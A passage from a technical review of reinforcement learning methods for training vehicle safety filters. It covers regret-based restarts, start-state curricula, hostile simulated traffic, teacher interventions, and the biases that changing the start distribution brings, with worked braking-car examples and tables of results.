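Choosing restart states by regret helps avoid repeated restarts from unrecoverable ones. If the braking car restarts two seconds before the crash, it never survives. That state's regret is high at the first evaluation, when it is calculated against a perfect score, but later falls to zero because the car's score and the best recorded score are both zero. A method that favoured states with a high crash rate would keep returning there.

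However, the estimated regret also falls to zero in states where a rescue is possible but the policy has never achieved one. RARE gives every state some minimum weight, so it doesn't exclude these states completely.

Gros and colleagues tested RARE on Racetrack, a grid game in which a car must control its speed to reach a goal without hitting a wall, even though its acceleration sometimes fails. On one map, an agent trained with deep Q-learning, a standard algorithm, reached the goal with probability 0.50, compared with 0.65 for Go-Explore and 0.74 for RARE. RARE did better on the two harder maps of the three in the main comparison, and about the same on the easiest. In a second game, with moving obstacles and a door, deep Q-learning never found the goal, and both versions of RARE clearly beat Go-Explore.

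These averages leave out training runs in which the agent never reached the goal. To test the regret estimate separately, the researchers designed a map where even the best driver often fails from some cells. RARE-ID with regret performed better than a version that simply favoured low scores. Without regret, RARE-PR trained too much on the cells where it had little left to gain.

The evaluations can take about 380 runs per state to estimate a probability to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. Evaluating all 151 archived states on one of the maps can therefore take about 57,000 runs, compared with 10,000 training episodes between evaluations. The published pseudocode doesn't count these runs towards the training budget. In a simulator that runs only in real time, they would take too long to be practical.

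RARE can also work without a restore function. A separate policy, trained to reach a requested state, can take the agent there from an ordinary start. A racing car would then have to repeat the run-up every time.

### From a grid to continuous control

In the bachelor's thesis *Lifting the RARE Algorithm to Continuous State and Action Spaces* (2025), Scherer tried the method on simulated robots with continuous steering and speed. The simulator had no restore function, so Scherer modified it to recover the complete physical state, including speeds and object positions.

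In the main task, a robot earns reward for driving fast along the edge of a circle. Walls cut across the circle on two sides at the middle difficulty level and on all four sides at the hardest. Touching a wall ends the episode. Scherer trained each method with five seeds, using PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), the algorithm behind the racing filter.

The results were mixed. With SAC, both versions of RARE raised the average survival probability of a car-like robot at both levels with walls. With PPO at the middle level, plain training had slightly better averages for the same robot, but its survival varied more between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.22 compared with 0.06 for RARE-ID. For a simpler robot at the hardest level, plain SAC survived almost every episode, and both versions of RARE did considerably worse. Adding a penalty for crashes generally reduced any advantage RARE had.

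A second task, in which the robot had to reach a series of goals among obstacles, shows why reward and safety need separate measurements. When the robot earned reward only for reaching a goal, PPO with RARE-ID scored 5.58 at the hardest level, compared with 1.30 for plain PPO. But its survival probability was only 0.36, compared with 0.85 for plain PPO. Scherer suggests that the plain policy stayed safe mostly by doing very little. Each figure comes from a single training run.

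The program grouped archived states by location alone and kept one from each group, which may also have hurt RARE's performance. In the braking example, a car stopped 110 m from the wall would be in the same group as a car passing that point at 39 m/s. Scherer acknowledges that sorting by location loses information and suggests a richer description of the states. The evaluations also measured regret in total reward, so the method did not directly search for states where survival could improve.

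Scherer had expected RARE to crash more often during training because it deliberately puts the robot in difficult positions, but in general it didn't. One possible reason given in the thesis is that the policy quickly learned to handle these positions.

### Learning from a crash without going back

A program can let the agent continue after a crash, as MetaDrive's safety environments do, instead of returning it to the moment before. *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* (2026) does this for robot navigation, allowing several collisions before a full reset. Each collision still counts as the end of an episode in the value calculation, so later rewards can't make the collision look better. The program also leaves the first step after each collision out of the replay buffer.

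The robot then gets another attempt close to the obstacle it has just hit, whereas the braking car would need a new run-up.

*ReBound* (2026) studies fast driving and uses a fixed policy to return the car to a drivable position after a collision. Its value calculation continues from the recovered state, discounted by the time the recovery took. With γ = 0.992 and 30 steps a second, a three-second recovery would roughly halve the value of what follows. Treating the collision as final would ignore everything after it, while ignoring the recovery time would penalize collisions too little. A safety learner that tracks the worst margin doesn't need this correction, because driving well after a crash can't improve that margin.

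An agent can also collect its crashes and train on them without starting any new episode nearby. *RefineDrive* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2026) does this with a model that predicts the car's path for the next four seconds from a camera image and recent motion. The method runs the model on its training scenes and uses a simulator to find the predicted paths that cause a collision or leave the road.

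For each failure, the program records when it happened and what the car hit or which side of the road it left. It then searches a database of human driving for a similar path that would have been safe in that scene. The model learns to produce this description and the corrected path when given the scene and its own failed prediction. Reinforcement learning follows, with a reward that is always higher for a safe path than for an unsafe one. After training, the model predicts a path directly from the scene.

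After a restart, the agent must find a way to avoid the crash by itself, whereas this method gives it one. The method also avoids training the model to correct unavoidable failures, because it provides no correction when the search finds no safe path. The table shows how much each stage contributes. Scores are out of 100, and higher is better.

| Training | Avoiding collisions | Staying on the road | Time to collision | Progress | Overall |
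|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 98.6 | 95.8 | 95.4 | 81.1 | 87.7 |
| Corrections only | 98.7 | 96.4 | 95.9 | 82.0 | 88.6 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 97.8 | 97.7 | 94.1 | 88.8 | 91.2 |
| Both | 98.7 | 98.2 | 95.9 | 87.2 | 91.7 |

Most of the overall gain comes from reinforcement learning, but used alone it makes the model collide more as well as drive further. Training on corrected failures first prevents the increase in collisions but somewhat reduces progress.

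The choice of correction also made a small difference. The overall score after the correction stage was 88.2 when the model learned from the human driver's actual path in each scene, compared with 88.6 when it learned from the other corrections. The human paths themselves scored slightly higher, so Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to the smaller change that the other corrections required of the model. However, they don't report the spread between training runs.

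## Does it help to make the start states harder step by step?

An engineer can also start the agent in easy states and move to harder ones as it improves, which is called a *curriculum*. Curricula clearly help robots learn to reach goals they would almost never reach by chance. The evidence that they help agents avoid crashes is weaker, because the main driving experiments changed the traffic as well as the order in which the agent met it.

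### Working backwards from a goal

In *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Florensa, Held and colleagues trained simulated robots on tasks such as placing a ring on a peg or turning a key in a lock. The robot earned a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. From most start states it never reached the goal by chance, so it had no reward to learn from. Their method starts the robot next to the goal and moves the starts further away as the robot learns. The survey *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) traces the idea to an earlier method called learning from easy missions, which treated a start as closer to the goal if the goal looked larger in the robot's camera image.

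The method needs one example of a state at the goal. It then repeats these steps:

1. From states on its list of starts, the program takes random actions for 50 steps at a time. It adds every state along the way to the list until there are 10,000.
2. It picks 200 of these states and adds 100 starts from earlier rounds, so that the robot doesn't forget what it has learned.
3. It trains the policy from these 300 starts and records how often the robot reaches the goal from each.
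4. It keeps the starts with a success rate between 0.1 and 0.9 and returns to step 1.

At success rates above 0.9, the robot has mastered the start, and below 0.1 it earns too little reward to learn from. The program estimates these rates from the training episodes, so it needs no extra test runs. If every episode ran to its usual limit of 500 steps, each start would get fewer than two episodes per round, so the estimates can be rough, but Florensa and colleagues found them good enough.

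With starts spread evenly over the whole area, the robot reached the goal about 10% of the time in the ring task and 2% in the key task, and only when the ring was already on the peg or the key was very close to its final position. With the curriculum, it succeeded from a wide range of distant starts. A version that skipped step 4 and kept every start learned more slowly than the full curriculum, but still did better than evenly spread starts. Moving the starts outwards therefore helped by itself, and selecting them by success rate helped further.

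Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Parallelized Reverse Curriculum Generation*, warn that the starts generated in one round may be biased, which can make the policy overfit to them or slow the expansion. They train several policies at once, each with its own value network, and periodically swap the value networks among the policies. They report better performance and faster convergence.

### Working towards failure

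A safety curriculum has to start the agent far from failure and gradually move the start states closer, because few actions still avoid failure once it is near. This is the opposite of a curriculum for reaching a goal, which starts near the goal because the agent has little left to do there.

The table shows a possible schedule for the braking car at 40 m/s. The third column gives the longest time the car can coast before it must brake fully, and the last column gives the weakest constant braking that still stops it in time.

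| Spare distance V | Distance to the wall | Longest delay | Weakest constant braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 150 m | 37 steps | 67% |
| 20 m | 120 m | 15 steps | 83% |
| 10 m | 110 m | 7 steps | 91% |
| 5 m | 105 m | 3 steps | 95% |
| 2 m | 102 m | 1 step | 98% |
| 1 m | 101 m | none | 99% |

The program could advance to the next stage when the car stops in time in at least 45 of 50 test episodes. With a smaller test, it would often advance too early. If the true success rate is 80%, the policy has a 5% chance of passing this test, but a 38% chance of passing one that requires 9 successes out of 10. If the success rate falls below 10% after the program advances, the step was too large, and the program could insert a stage halfway between the two stages. A third of the starts could come from earlier stages, as in step 2 of the method above.

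The tests should run without exploration noise. Suppose the policy has learned to brake fully, but random noise during training reduces its average braking to 97%. The car then needs about 103 m to stop, so it passes the 5 m stage but fails at 2 m. If the program judged progress from training episodes, it would never advance past 2 m, even though the policy would stop in time without noise.

The engineer doesn't have to continue to 1 m. If the fallback policy is reliable only from 5 m, the safety filter can take over when V reaches 5 m instead of zero, although it will then intervene earlier.

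The schedule also has to change with speed. A delay of 15 steps requires 5 m of spare distance at 10 m/s but 20 m at 40 m/s, so it is better to define the stages by the delay they allow than by distance.

The success interval of Florensa and colleagues could replace the fixed stages, because it would move the starts towards the wall as the policy improves. If the policy coasts for a random 0 to 30 steps before it brakes fully, its success rate at 40 m/s is between 0.1 and 0.9 for starts with 4 to 36 m to spare. Once the longest delay has fallen to 10 steps, the interval covers starts with about 1.3 to 12 m to spare.

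Generating new starts by random actions is less straightforward. Florensa and colleagues assume that random actions can lead from the goal to every relevant start and back, which rules out major irreversible events such as a crash. In the braking example, V can never rise, because even full braking only keeps it constant. Random driving therefore moves the starts toward danger, as a safety curriculum needs, but it can also make them unrecoverable. If the car starts with 50 m to spare and averages 40 m/s for 50 steps, the last 13 states are unrecoverable.

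The lower threshold of 0.1 removes those states, because the car never survives from them. It also removes recoverable states that the policy hasn't yet learned to escape, but these can return later because the program keeps generating new states near the ones it has kept. Florensa and colleagues set all starting velocities to zero, which suited their slow tasks. They describe adding velocities as a fairly simple extension, which a driving version would need.

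Moving from easy to hard start states suits the fallback policy better than the value network. The policy can practise easy recoveries first, but a car that starts with 50 m to spare and brakes reasonably well doesn't crash, so the value network sees few examples of failure early in the schedule. Adding a few short episodes that start just in front of the wall would provide those examples.

A curriculum may also be less necessary here than in the ring and key tasks, because a safety learner receives a margin at every step, while those robots received no signal from distant starts. A fixed mix of ordinary and near-failure starts, as in Dyna-SAuR, might work just as well. Testing this would require an experiment that uses the same start states in both cases and changes only their order.

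### Separating the starts from the rest of the method

*Autonomous Reinforcement Learning via Subgoal Curricula* (Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) tests something close to this. Its method, VaPRL, is for robots that have to learn with very few resets. Between attempts at the task, the robot moves itself to a new start. It considers the states from which its value network estimates a good enough chance of reaching the goal, and chooses the one closest to the task's ordinary start states. If no state meets the threshold, it chooses the one with the highest value. So the robot begins near the goal and works back towards the ordinary starts as it improves.

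Sharma and colleagues measured the effect of the start states alone by having the simulator place the robot directly in the state chosen by the curriculum, so that travelling there could neither help nor hurt the robot's learning. They compared these starts with the ordinary start states and with states sampled uniformly from the whole state space. The task was to move a mug to one of four places on a table, in episodes of 200 steps. The curriculum starts gave the best performance.

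The published VaPRL result doesn't fully separate the effect of ordering the start states from the effect of choosing which states to use. The robot had a few demonstrations for this task, and VaPRL can choose its starts from demonstrated states, which are more likely to be useful than states picked evenly. The MEDAL experiment described earlier found a benefit on a similar task from starting in states that the best policy visits, without putting them in order. Comparing VaPRL with starts from the same demonstrated states in random order would show how much the curriculum adds. The evidence is also limited to learning curves for a single task.

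For a safety learner, the equivalent rule would choose the state closest to failure from which the network still predicts a rescue. If the network overestimated V by 10 m, the rule could choose starts up to 10 m beyond the point of no return, so the program should check some of these starts by simulating them.

### Changing the whole opening scene

In traffic, the difficulty of a start also depends on the road and the other vehicles. *Automatic Curriculum Learning for Driving Scenarios* (Abouelazm, Weinstein and colleagues, 2025) varies all of these in the CARLA simulator. The agent drives through intersections without traffic lights, using camera images and measurements of its own motion.

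The program represents each scene as a graph, with evenly spaced points along the road. A point can hold the agent's car, another vehicle, an obstacle or nothing. A random generator chooses the road layout, the agent's start and destination, and the number and type of other road users. It also gives each moving vehicle a destination, a desired speed and a sideways offset from the middle of its lane. An editor then makes two random changes at a time to promising scenes, such as adding a vehicle or changing the agent's destination.

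The program scores a scene by how much better the agent did than its value network predicted. It uses the value network's prediction error δ, as in the prioritised restarts of Tavakoli and colleagues. For an episode of T steps, the score is

(1/T) Σₜ max( Σₖ≥ₜ (γλ)ᵏ⁻ᵗ δₖ, 0 )

Here γ is 0.99 and λ is 0.9, so errors further ahead count less. Scenes the agent has mastered score low because they bring no surprises, and so do hopeless scenes, because the agent never does better than expected. The program keeps up to 1,000 high-scoring scenes. In 80% of rounds it trains the agent on some of them and then edits them, and in the rest it looks for new ones.

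This score has a weakness in safety training because it counts negative totals as zero. Suppose a scene is worth 10 if the car gets through and 0 if it crashes. If the network predicts 5 and the car gets through, the scene scores well because the agent did better than expected. If the network predicts 10 and the car crashes, the scene scores zero, even though this is the kind of mistake that matters most for a safety filter. A safety curriculum would also need to give weight to scenes where the agent does worse than predicted, while checking that the crash could have been avoided.

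Abouelazm and colleagues compared the curriculum with training on a fixed set of scenes and on random scenes. They tested each agent at intersections it had not seen. In the table, traffic density is the number of other road users and obstacles as a share of the maximum allowed.

| Traffic density | Result | Fixed scenes | Random scenes | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Success | 45% | 71% | 80% |
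| | Collision | 53% | 29% | 20% |
| 0.75 | Success | 31% | 55% | 68% |
| | Collision | 67% | 45% | 32% |
| 1.0 | Success | 16% | 35% | 56% |
| | Collision | 83% | 65% | 44% |

The agent trained with the curriculum also learned faster. At full density, it succeeded in 50% of tests after one million updates, while the agent trained on random scenes reached 35% after two million. The success rates are reported without any spread between training runs, so it is hard to say how much luck contributed.

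Late in training, the curriculum's scenes contained more road users than the random ones. Some of the curriculum's advantage in dense traffic may therefore come from more practice in dense traffic rather than from the order of the scenes. A third condition with equally dense random scenes would have been a useful comparison.

The agents also drove slowly, at about 2.3 m/s after the curriculum. They could stop within 35 cm if they had the braking car's brakes. The danger came from misjudging other vehicles, so we can infer little from the result about a car going too fast to make a corner.

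### Traffic that turns hostile later

A scene can also become dangerous without a harder start, because another driver does something unexpected. Suppose the braking car follows another car with the same brakes at 40 m/s, with a gap of 20 m. If the car in front brakes fully, the follower has 15 steps to react. An engineer can make the start harder by reducing the gap to 5 m, which leaves 3 steps, or leave the start unchanged and make the car in front brake more often.

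Harder start states change which states the learner practises in but leave the safe set the same, whereas hostile traffic can change the safe set. For example, a follower 2 m behind another car is safe if that car never brakes, but has only one step to react if it does. A learner trained against hostile drivers will therefore keep a larger distance. Training against drivers that are too hostile would make the learner useless for close racing. Oh and colleagues raised this objection to training against opponents that try to hit the car.

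In *From Attacks to Curricula*, Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) train a driving agent with hostile traffic that becomes more frequent as training proceeds. Their method, AlignADV, replays 480 recorded traffic scenes in MetaDrive, 382 for training and 98 for testing. Each scene lasts nine seconds, including one second of history. The program keeps the opening but replaces the later path of one nearby vehicle. A trajectory model proposes 32 paths, and the program picks a plausible one that is likely to cause a collision with the current agent.

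Some of these collisions would be unavoidable, so Mei and colleagues test the proposed paths with a rule-based expert driver that knows where every vehicle will go. A scene counts as solvable if the expert avoids a collision and completes at least 85% of its route. They then train the trajectory model on pairs of paths to prefer the solvable ones. In their comparison, the number of unsolvable scenes fell from 606 to 20, and the solvable share rose from 96% to almost 100%. The scenes stayed about as dangerous, with the smallest time to collision still averaging 0.58 seconds. As with the earlier recovery tests, the expert's failure doesn't prove that no driver could have escaped. And because the expert knows the future, a scene can count as solvable even if a driver without that knowledge would have no chance.

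The program predicts the agent's chance of success, p, in each scene and chooses scenes with probability proportional to 1 − p. A scene with a 10% chance of success therefore comes up nine times as often as one with a 90% chance. The predictor uses the agent's actions in 149 standard situations, along with the agent's actions and estimated values in states from an earlier run of the scene. Its predictions were right 73% of the time, and of the tenth of cases it rated most likely to fail, 88.5% did end in failure.

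This rule sets no minimum success rate, unlike the interval used by Florensa and colleagues. It gives the highest weight to scenes where the agent cannot succeed, so the method depends on removing them beforehand.

The table shows the share of test episodes that ended in a crash, with the spread between training runs.

| Training scenes | How the program chose them | Crashes in recorded traffic | Crashes in hostile traffic |
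|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded only | At random | 18.7% ± 2.7 | 40.3% ± 1.5 |
| Hostile | At random | 16.0% ± 1.3 | 35.8% ± 2.0 |
| Hostile but solvable | At random | 14.8% ± 2.6 | 33.3% ± 1.3 |
| Hostile but solvable | By fixed difficulty | 14.7% ± 2.3 | 35.5% ± 4.4 |
| Hostile but solvable | By the agent's past results | 14.9% ± 1.1 | 35.0% ± 1.9 |
| Hostile but solvable | By predicted success | 11.8% ± 1.8 | 31.4% ± 3.5 |

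The last four rows are the most relevant to order because they all use the solvable generator. Choosing scenes by a fixed measure of difficulty or by past results was no better than choosing at random, and both did slightly worse on average in hostile traffic. Only choosing by predictions of the agent's current success lowered the crash rate, but in hostile traffic the drop of about two points was smaller than the spread between runs. A curriculum can fail to help if it misjudges what the agent finds difficult.

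Adding hostile traffic also reduced crashes in ordinary traffic. The complete method needed 41% fewer training steps than training with unrestricted hostile traffic to bring the crash rate in recorded traffic below 16%. Mei and colleagues trained a driving policy that maximises a sum of rewards, so it is uncertain whether a safety value function would benefit as much.

### Keeping a weak learner away from danger

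Some curricula make training easier by pulling the agent back before it fails. This makes sense on a physical machine, where each crash costs money. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues, 2020) uses a second program, the teacher, with a fixed set of *interventions*. Each intervention has a set of trigger states and a rule for moving the agent, or student, from a trigger state to a safe one. If the trigger states completely surround the failure set, the student can't fail during training. A limit on how often the student may trigger the teacher discourages it from relying on help it won't have after training.

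The teacher decides which intervention to use at each stage. It moves to the next stage when the student's average reward is high enough and the student needs rescuing rarely enough. The program tunes these thresholds and the order of the interventions by training one student after another and comparing their final performance.

In one experiment, students learned to land a simulated spacecraft on the moon. The teacher could use a narrow or a wide funnel above the landing pad, and the narrow one kept the craft close to a safe approach. After a rescue, the craft continued from a safe state with zero velocity. The best sequence started with the narrow funnel and then switched to the wide one.

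| Training | Success in testing | Failures in testing | Average failures during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, then wide | 88.4% | 10.5% | 1.6 |
| Narrow only | 72.4% | 30.0% | 1.0 |
| Wide only | 81.4% | 17.6% | 3.4 |
| No intervention | 90.1% | 7.9% | 1,228.8 |

Turchetta and colleagues explain that the narrow funnel makes learning fast at first but keeps students out of large parts of the state space, so they stop improving early. Students trained with the full sequence did almost as well as those without a teacher, and had less than one training failure for every 700 among those without a teacher. With noisy sensors, students trained with the sequence failed slightly less often in testing than those without a teacher (10.5% against 11.8%), so the small gap in the table may not mean much.

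These students had to learn one good way to land, but a safety filter needs an accurate boundary, and the teacher keeps the learner from reaching it. Suppose a teacher stops the braking car whenever V falls to 20 m. At 40 m/s this removes every near-failure state from the data. If the learner treats each rescue as a failure, it will place the boundary 120 m from the wall instead of 100 m. Lowering the trigger to 5 m makes most of the missing states available, but training then has to correct the value network's earlier estimates for them.

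Hildisch, Ghignone and colleagues (2025), in *Drive Fast, Learn Faster*, use a simpler limit on a physical F1TENTH car that learns without a simulator. A conventional controller drives the car, and the learned policy adds small corrections to its steering and speed. The limit applies to the angle between the car's heading and the reference line. If the angle becomes too large, the episode ends, the learned policy switches off, and the conventional controller steers the car back. A new episode begins when the car is aligned again.

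The limit increases by a fixed amount after every clean lap and decreases by the same amount when the car crosses the edge of the track, so it rises over time as long as clean laps outnumber violations. This is a much lower standard than 45 successes out of 50. The limit is mainly meant to stop the car from leaving the track pointed at a barrier, which gives the controller more time to recover.

Hildisch and colleagues also cap the speed of the policy that drives without a conventional controller's help. The cap starts at 1 m/s and rises by 0.5 m/s each time the policy completes three clean laps in a row, so reaching the maximum of 7 m/s takes at least 36 clean laps.

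With the complete system, the learned corrections reduced the best lap time on the main track with high-grip tyres from 10.41 to 9.26 seconds after one battery charge of training. The conventional controller never crossed the edge in its 20 test laps, but the learned version crossed it up to twice in a run on this track and up to five times on another, mostly by clipping corners. The researchers tested several parts of the training method separately, but not the heading limit, so its contribution is unknown.

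Both limits keep a safety learner from collecting data it needs. The heading limit ends an episode as the car begins to slide, so the learner gets little practice at catching a slide, and the conventional controller's recovery isn't part of the episode. The speed cap keeps the learner away from the high-speed part of the boundary until late in training. In a simulator, where a crash wastes only time, the braking car could start at 40 m/s from the first episode, with 50 m to spare.

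## What bias does a changed start distribution bring, and what can be corrected?

A learner that starts many episodes close to failure gets data that don't resemble ordinary driving. Whether this makes its value estimates wrong depends largely on how the program stores them.

If the learner keeps a separate entry for every state, changing the reset distribution introduces no bias as long as every state-action pair keeps being visited. The start distribution doesn't appear in the safety Bellman equation, so it doesn't affect the solution. For the braking car at 40 m/s with 104 m to go, V is 4 whether 1% or 90% of episodes begin there. Extra visits only make the entry converge sooner to that value.

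Training from extra start states can also improve the policy from the ordinary ones. Tavakoli and colleagues point out that a policy is optimal from a given start only if it is also optimal from every state it can reach from there. So a car that practises braking 105 m from the wall is also improving the later part of a drive that begins at rest.

### Accuracy moves to where the data are

A neural network has far fewer parameters than there are states, so an update that improves its estimate in one state also changes its estimates in many others. Tavakoli and colleagues explain the consequence with a common training objective:

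L(w) = Σₛ ρ(s) Σₐ π(a|s) (q(s,a) − q̂(s,a,w))²

Here w stands for the network's parameters, q(s,a) for the true value of action a in state s, and q̂ for the network's estimate of it. π(a|s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, and ρ(s) is the share of the data that comes from state s. Minimizing the total error favors accuracy in states where ρ is large. Since ρ depends on where episodes begin, a new start distribution changes how much each state's errors add to the total.

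For example, suppose all the cars are 60 m from the wall. V is then 60 − v²/16, a curve that reaches zero at 31 m/s. Suppose also that the network could only fit a straight line to its data.

| Speeds in the training data | Speed at which the line reaches zero | Effect on the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 20 m/s | 48 m/s | Intervenes much too late |
| 0 and 40 m/s | 24 m/s | Intervenes too early |
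| 28 and 34 m/s | 30.8 m/s | Almost exactly right |

For a stationary car, the last line predicts 120 m to spare instead of 60 m. This error does not affect a filter that uses only the sign of V. The shift in accuracy is therefore partly what the engineer wants, but it becomes a problem when errors in ordinary states grow large enough to change the sign of V there.

The gradual filter in the racing trial is more sensitive because it compares Q with 70% of V. Suppose the braking car is travelling at 40 m/s with 150 m to go, so V is 50, and the network underestimates every value there by 45. One step of acceleration reduces the margin by about 2 m, so the network estimates V as 5 and Q as 3. This Q is below the required 3.5, so the filter corrects a driver who has 50 m to spare. The last-resort filter would not intervene.

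The trial doesn't show how often such errors occurred, because Oh and colleagues don't report how many interventions were unnecessary. The last-resort filter should act only at the edge of the safe set, but it was active for a fifth of the session. Perhaps inexperienced drivers kept reaching the edge, or perhaps the network placed it too early.

Besides keeping the ordinary starts, Tavakoli and colleagues recommend using a network large enough for the task. They think this is usually possible in deep reinforcement learning, because the networks tend to be large and many of the problems are fairly simple, though they acknowledge no guarantee. The racing filter's value network has three layers of 256 units, or roughly 170,000 parameters if all three are hidden layers. It learned from 12.8 million steps, about 75 per parameter, so it probably can't fit every step closely.

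### Replaying a crash and restarting before it

An engineer who wants more crash data can also keep the start distribution unchanged and replay stored crashes more often. In a random environment, this creates a bias that restarting from near-failure states avoids.

Suppose a car's tyres grip nine times out of ten when it brakes. If they grip, the next state is worth 10, and if they slip, it is worth −10, so braking is worth 8 on average. After 100 attempts, the buffer holds 90 grips and 10 slips. If the program replays each slip nine times as often as each grip, the network trains on equal numbers of both and learns a value of 0, which would be correct if the tyres slipped half the time.

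If the program instead restores the state just before a slip and lets the car brake again, the tyres still grip nine times out of ten. The restart changes how often this state comes up but not what tends to happen next, so Tavakoli and colleagues didn't need the statistical correction usually used with prioritised replay. The braking car's physics aren't random, so replaying its crashes would only change ρ.

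A simulator can also make the failures themselves more frequent. *FIRE* (2022) does this for rare failures in computer networks, using Q-learning. If the true chance of a failure is ε and the simulator uses ε̂, the program multiplies the update by ε/ε̂ after a failure and by (1 − ε)/(1 − ε̂) otherwise. In the tyre example, raising slips from 10% to 50% gives weights of 0.2 for a slip and 1.8 for a grip, which bring the average back to 8. The method adjusts ε̂ during training but keeps it within fixed limits, so neither weight becomes extremely large.

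### Conditions the agent can't see

Restarting keeps the learned failure probabilities correct only if the agent can observe everything that affects them. Suppose a car fails at a corner with probability 0.8 on a wet road and 0.1 on a dry one, and the two roads look the same to the agent. If half of the training episodes are wet, the network learns a failure probability of 0.45. If only 5% of real drives are wet, the correct probability is 0.135.

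This mixture can arise without anyone choosing it. Suppose an agent drives on wet roads 5% of the time, but 30% of its crashes at this corner happen on wet roads because they make crashes more likely. If it saves a scene after each crash, 30% of its saved scenes will be wet. Restarts from those scenes then repeat the wet conditions along with the position and speed.

Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, analyse this problem for curricula that choose training conditions. They show that the shift does no harm if the agent's observations fully reveal the condition and training includes every condition that occurs in use. If the observations don't fully reveal the condition, the agent has to rely partly on how common each condition was in training.

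Suppose the car has just detected a small slide. The table shows how the bias shrinks as a slide becomes better evidence of a wet road.

| How much likelier a slide is on a wet road | Failure probability with 5% wet drives | Failure probability with 50% wet drives |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| 20 times | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 times | 0.79 | 0.80 |

A longer history of observations can therefore reduce the bias. The racing filter's observations include measurements from the last four steps, which cover little more than a tenth of a second at 30 steps a second.

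Even a small shift can change which action is best. In one of Jiang and colleagues' experiments, an agent crosses up to eight rooms and then must eat an apple or a banana. The apple is correct in 70% of episodes, for a reward of 3, and the banana is correct in the rest, for a reward of 10. Always choosing the banana averages 3.0, compared with 2.1 for the apple. If a curriculum raised the apple's share to 80%, the apple would average 2.4 and the banana 2.0. The researchers' ordinary curriculum kept changing this share and performed worst of the methods they compared. When they fixed the share at 70% and let the curriculum vary only the rooms, the agent learned to handle more complicated layouts.

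An engineer can apply the same remedy to driving by choosing positions and speeds freely but drawing the weather at its real frequency. But the agent then gets little practice in rare conditions. Jiang and colleagues designed SAMPLR to address this and tested it on a simulated racing car that drives over invisible black ice. A curriculum chooses the tracks, including icy ones. At each step, a second simulator copies the car's exact physical state and redraws the ice according to its probability given what the car has experienced so far. The agent chooses an action from what it observes in the first simulator, but learns from the result in the second.

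The table shows average rewards on Formula 1 tracks that the agents hadn't seen in training, over ten training runs per method.

| Ice on the track | Random tracks | Ordinary curriculum | Curriculum with ice at its real frequency | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic, about 6% on average | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |

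SAMPLR's lead at 40% and 60% is statistically significant, and it lost almost no performance in realistic conditions. The ordinary curriculum did badly because it showed the agent less ice than random sampling did. It favoured tracks where the agent seemed to have the most reward left to gain, and those tended to be free of ice. Another curriculum may instead show too much ice and make the driver too timid, so an engineer has to measure the mixture that a curriculum produces.

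SAMPLR needs a simulator that can restore an exact state, which the Assetto Corsa reset can't do. It also requires knowing how common each condition really is. Oh and colleagues kept the weather fixed, with an ideal track, no wind and no tyre wear. Their filter therefore can't have learned the wrong mixture of wet and dry, but it has no experience of wet roads, and reweighting dry data can't supply it.

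Other cars may be a hidden condition in this setup. The filter observes only the nearest opponent. Training included several opponents, while the drivers in the trial faced one. During training, a second car could be nearby but unobserved, so the same observation may have been more dangerous in training than in the trial. This would make the filter too cautious near other cars, though nobody has measured the effect.

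Even a correct average may be unsuitable for a safety filter. Suppose the braking car can slow at 8 m/s² on a dry road but only 5 m/s² on a wet one, and the surface is unknown until it brakes. From 40 m/s it needs 100 m to stop on the dry road and 160 m on the wet one. A network that averages the two values puts the limit at 130 m if half of its data are from wet roads. With a more realistic 5%, it puts the limit at 103 m, which is 57 m too late on every wet road. To ensure that the car can stop on either surface, the network must learn the worse value, 160 m. The share of wet-road data then no longer matters, as long as the training data include some.

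### Starts chosen by the learner's own values

In the racing pipeline, the states where practice begins depend partly on the learner's own Q. The adversarial scheme takes the action with the lowest Q, so if the network wrongly rates a dangerous action as safe, the scheme takes actions the network already rates as bad instead. The learner then lacks the data that would correct the error.

The fallback policy takes the action with the highest Q, so if the network rates a dangerous action above all others, the learner will try it, crash, and correct the error. If the network rates a dangerous action as fairly safe but not the safest, the fallback policy won't take it, and the error can persist. This matters in use because a human driver may choose any action, and the filter lets it through if its Q is high enough.

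Random initialisation limits the problem because it picks actions without using Q. It applies to 30% of episodes and to about half of the steps in the 40% that use the mixed scheme. If a tenth of the possible actions in some state are dangerous and the network's estimates don't reflect this, random initialisation will still take one of them about one time in ten when it acts in that state.

Random actions are much less likely to repeat the same mistake for long enough to matter. In Oh and colleagues' setup, each action changes the steering, throttle and brake, and random changes mostly cancel out. Twenty-five random steering changes typically turn the wheel about as far as five in the same direction. Random actions will therefore rarely reproduce a sustained error such as gradually turning in too early. Full-throttle mode does produce one sustained error, but it affects only the pedals.

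The hand-over still depends on Q even when the actions are random, because the phase can end only after Q falls below a threshold. If the car crashes first, the program presumably resets it. That crash would have exposed the error in Q, but it never reaches the replay buffer because the program stores only the learner's own steps.

An engineer could reduce this bias by ending some initialisation phases at a random time, regardless of Q. With a 1% chance of ending at each step, such a phase would last 100 steps on average, or 3.3 seconds. Storing the steps taken during the phase would also help. Dyna-SAuR partly avoids the problem because Eisele and colleagues pick its failure starts from runs that failed in the learned model, so a danger that the filter has missed becomes more common in training. Its high-reward starts must pass a Q threshold, but if a dangerous state wrongly passes, the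 agent only gets more practice in that state.

### Traces of the previous driver

The policy that brings the car to a dangerous state also affects the state's other features. Suppose the braking car always accelerates from rest, 300 m from the wall, before the learner takes over. Its speed at every hand-over then determines its distance, so V equals 300 − 3v²/16. A network could fit these starts perfectly while ignoring the distance. For a car at 40 m/s with 250 m to go, it would predict 0 m to spare, when the car has 150 m. For a car at 20 m/s with 20 m to go, it would predict 225 m to spare, when the car is already 5 m too close to stop.

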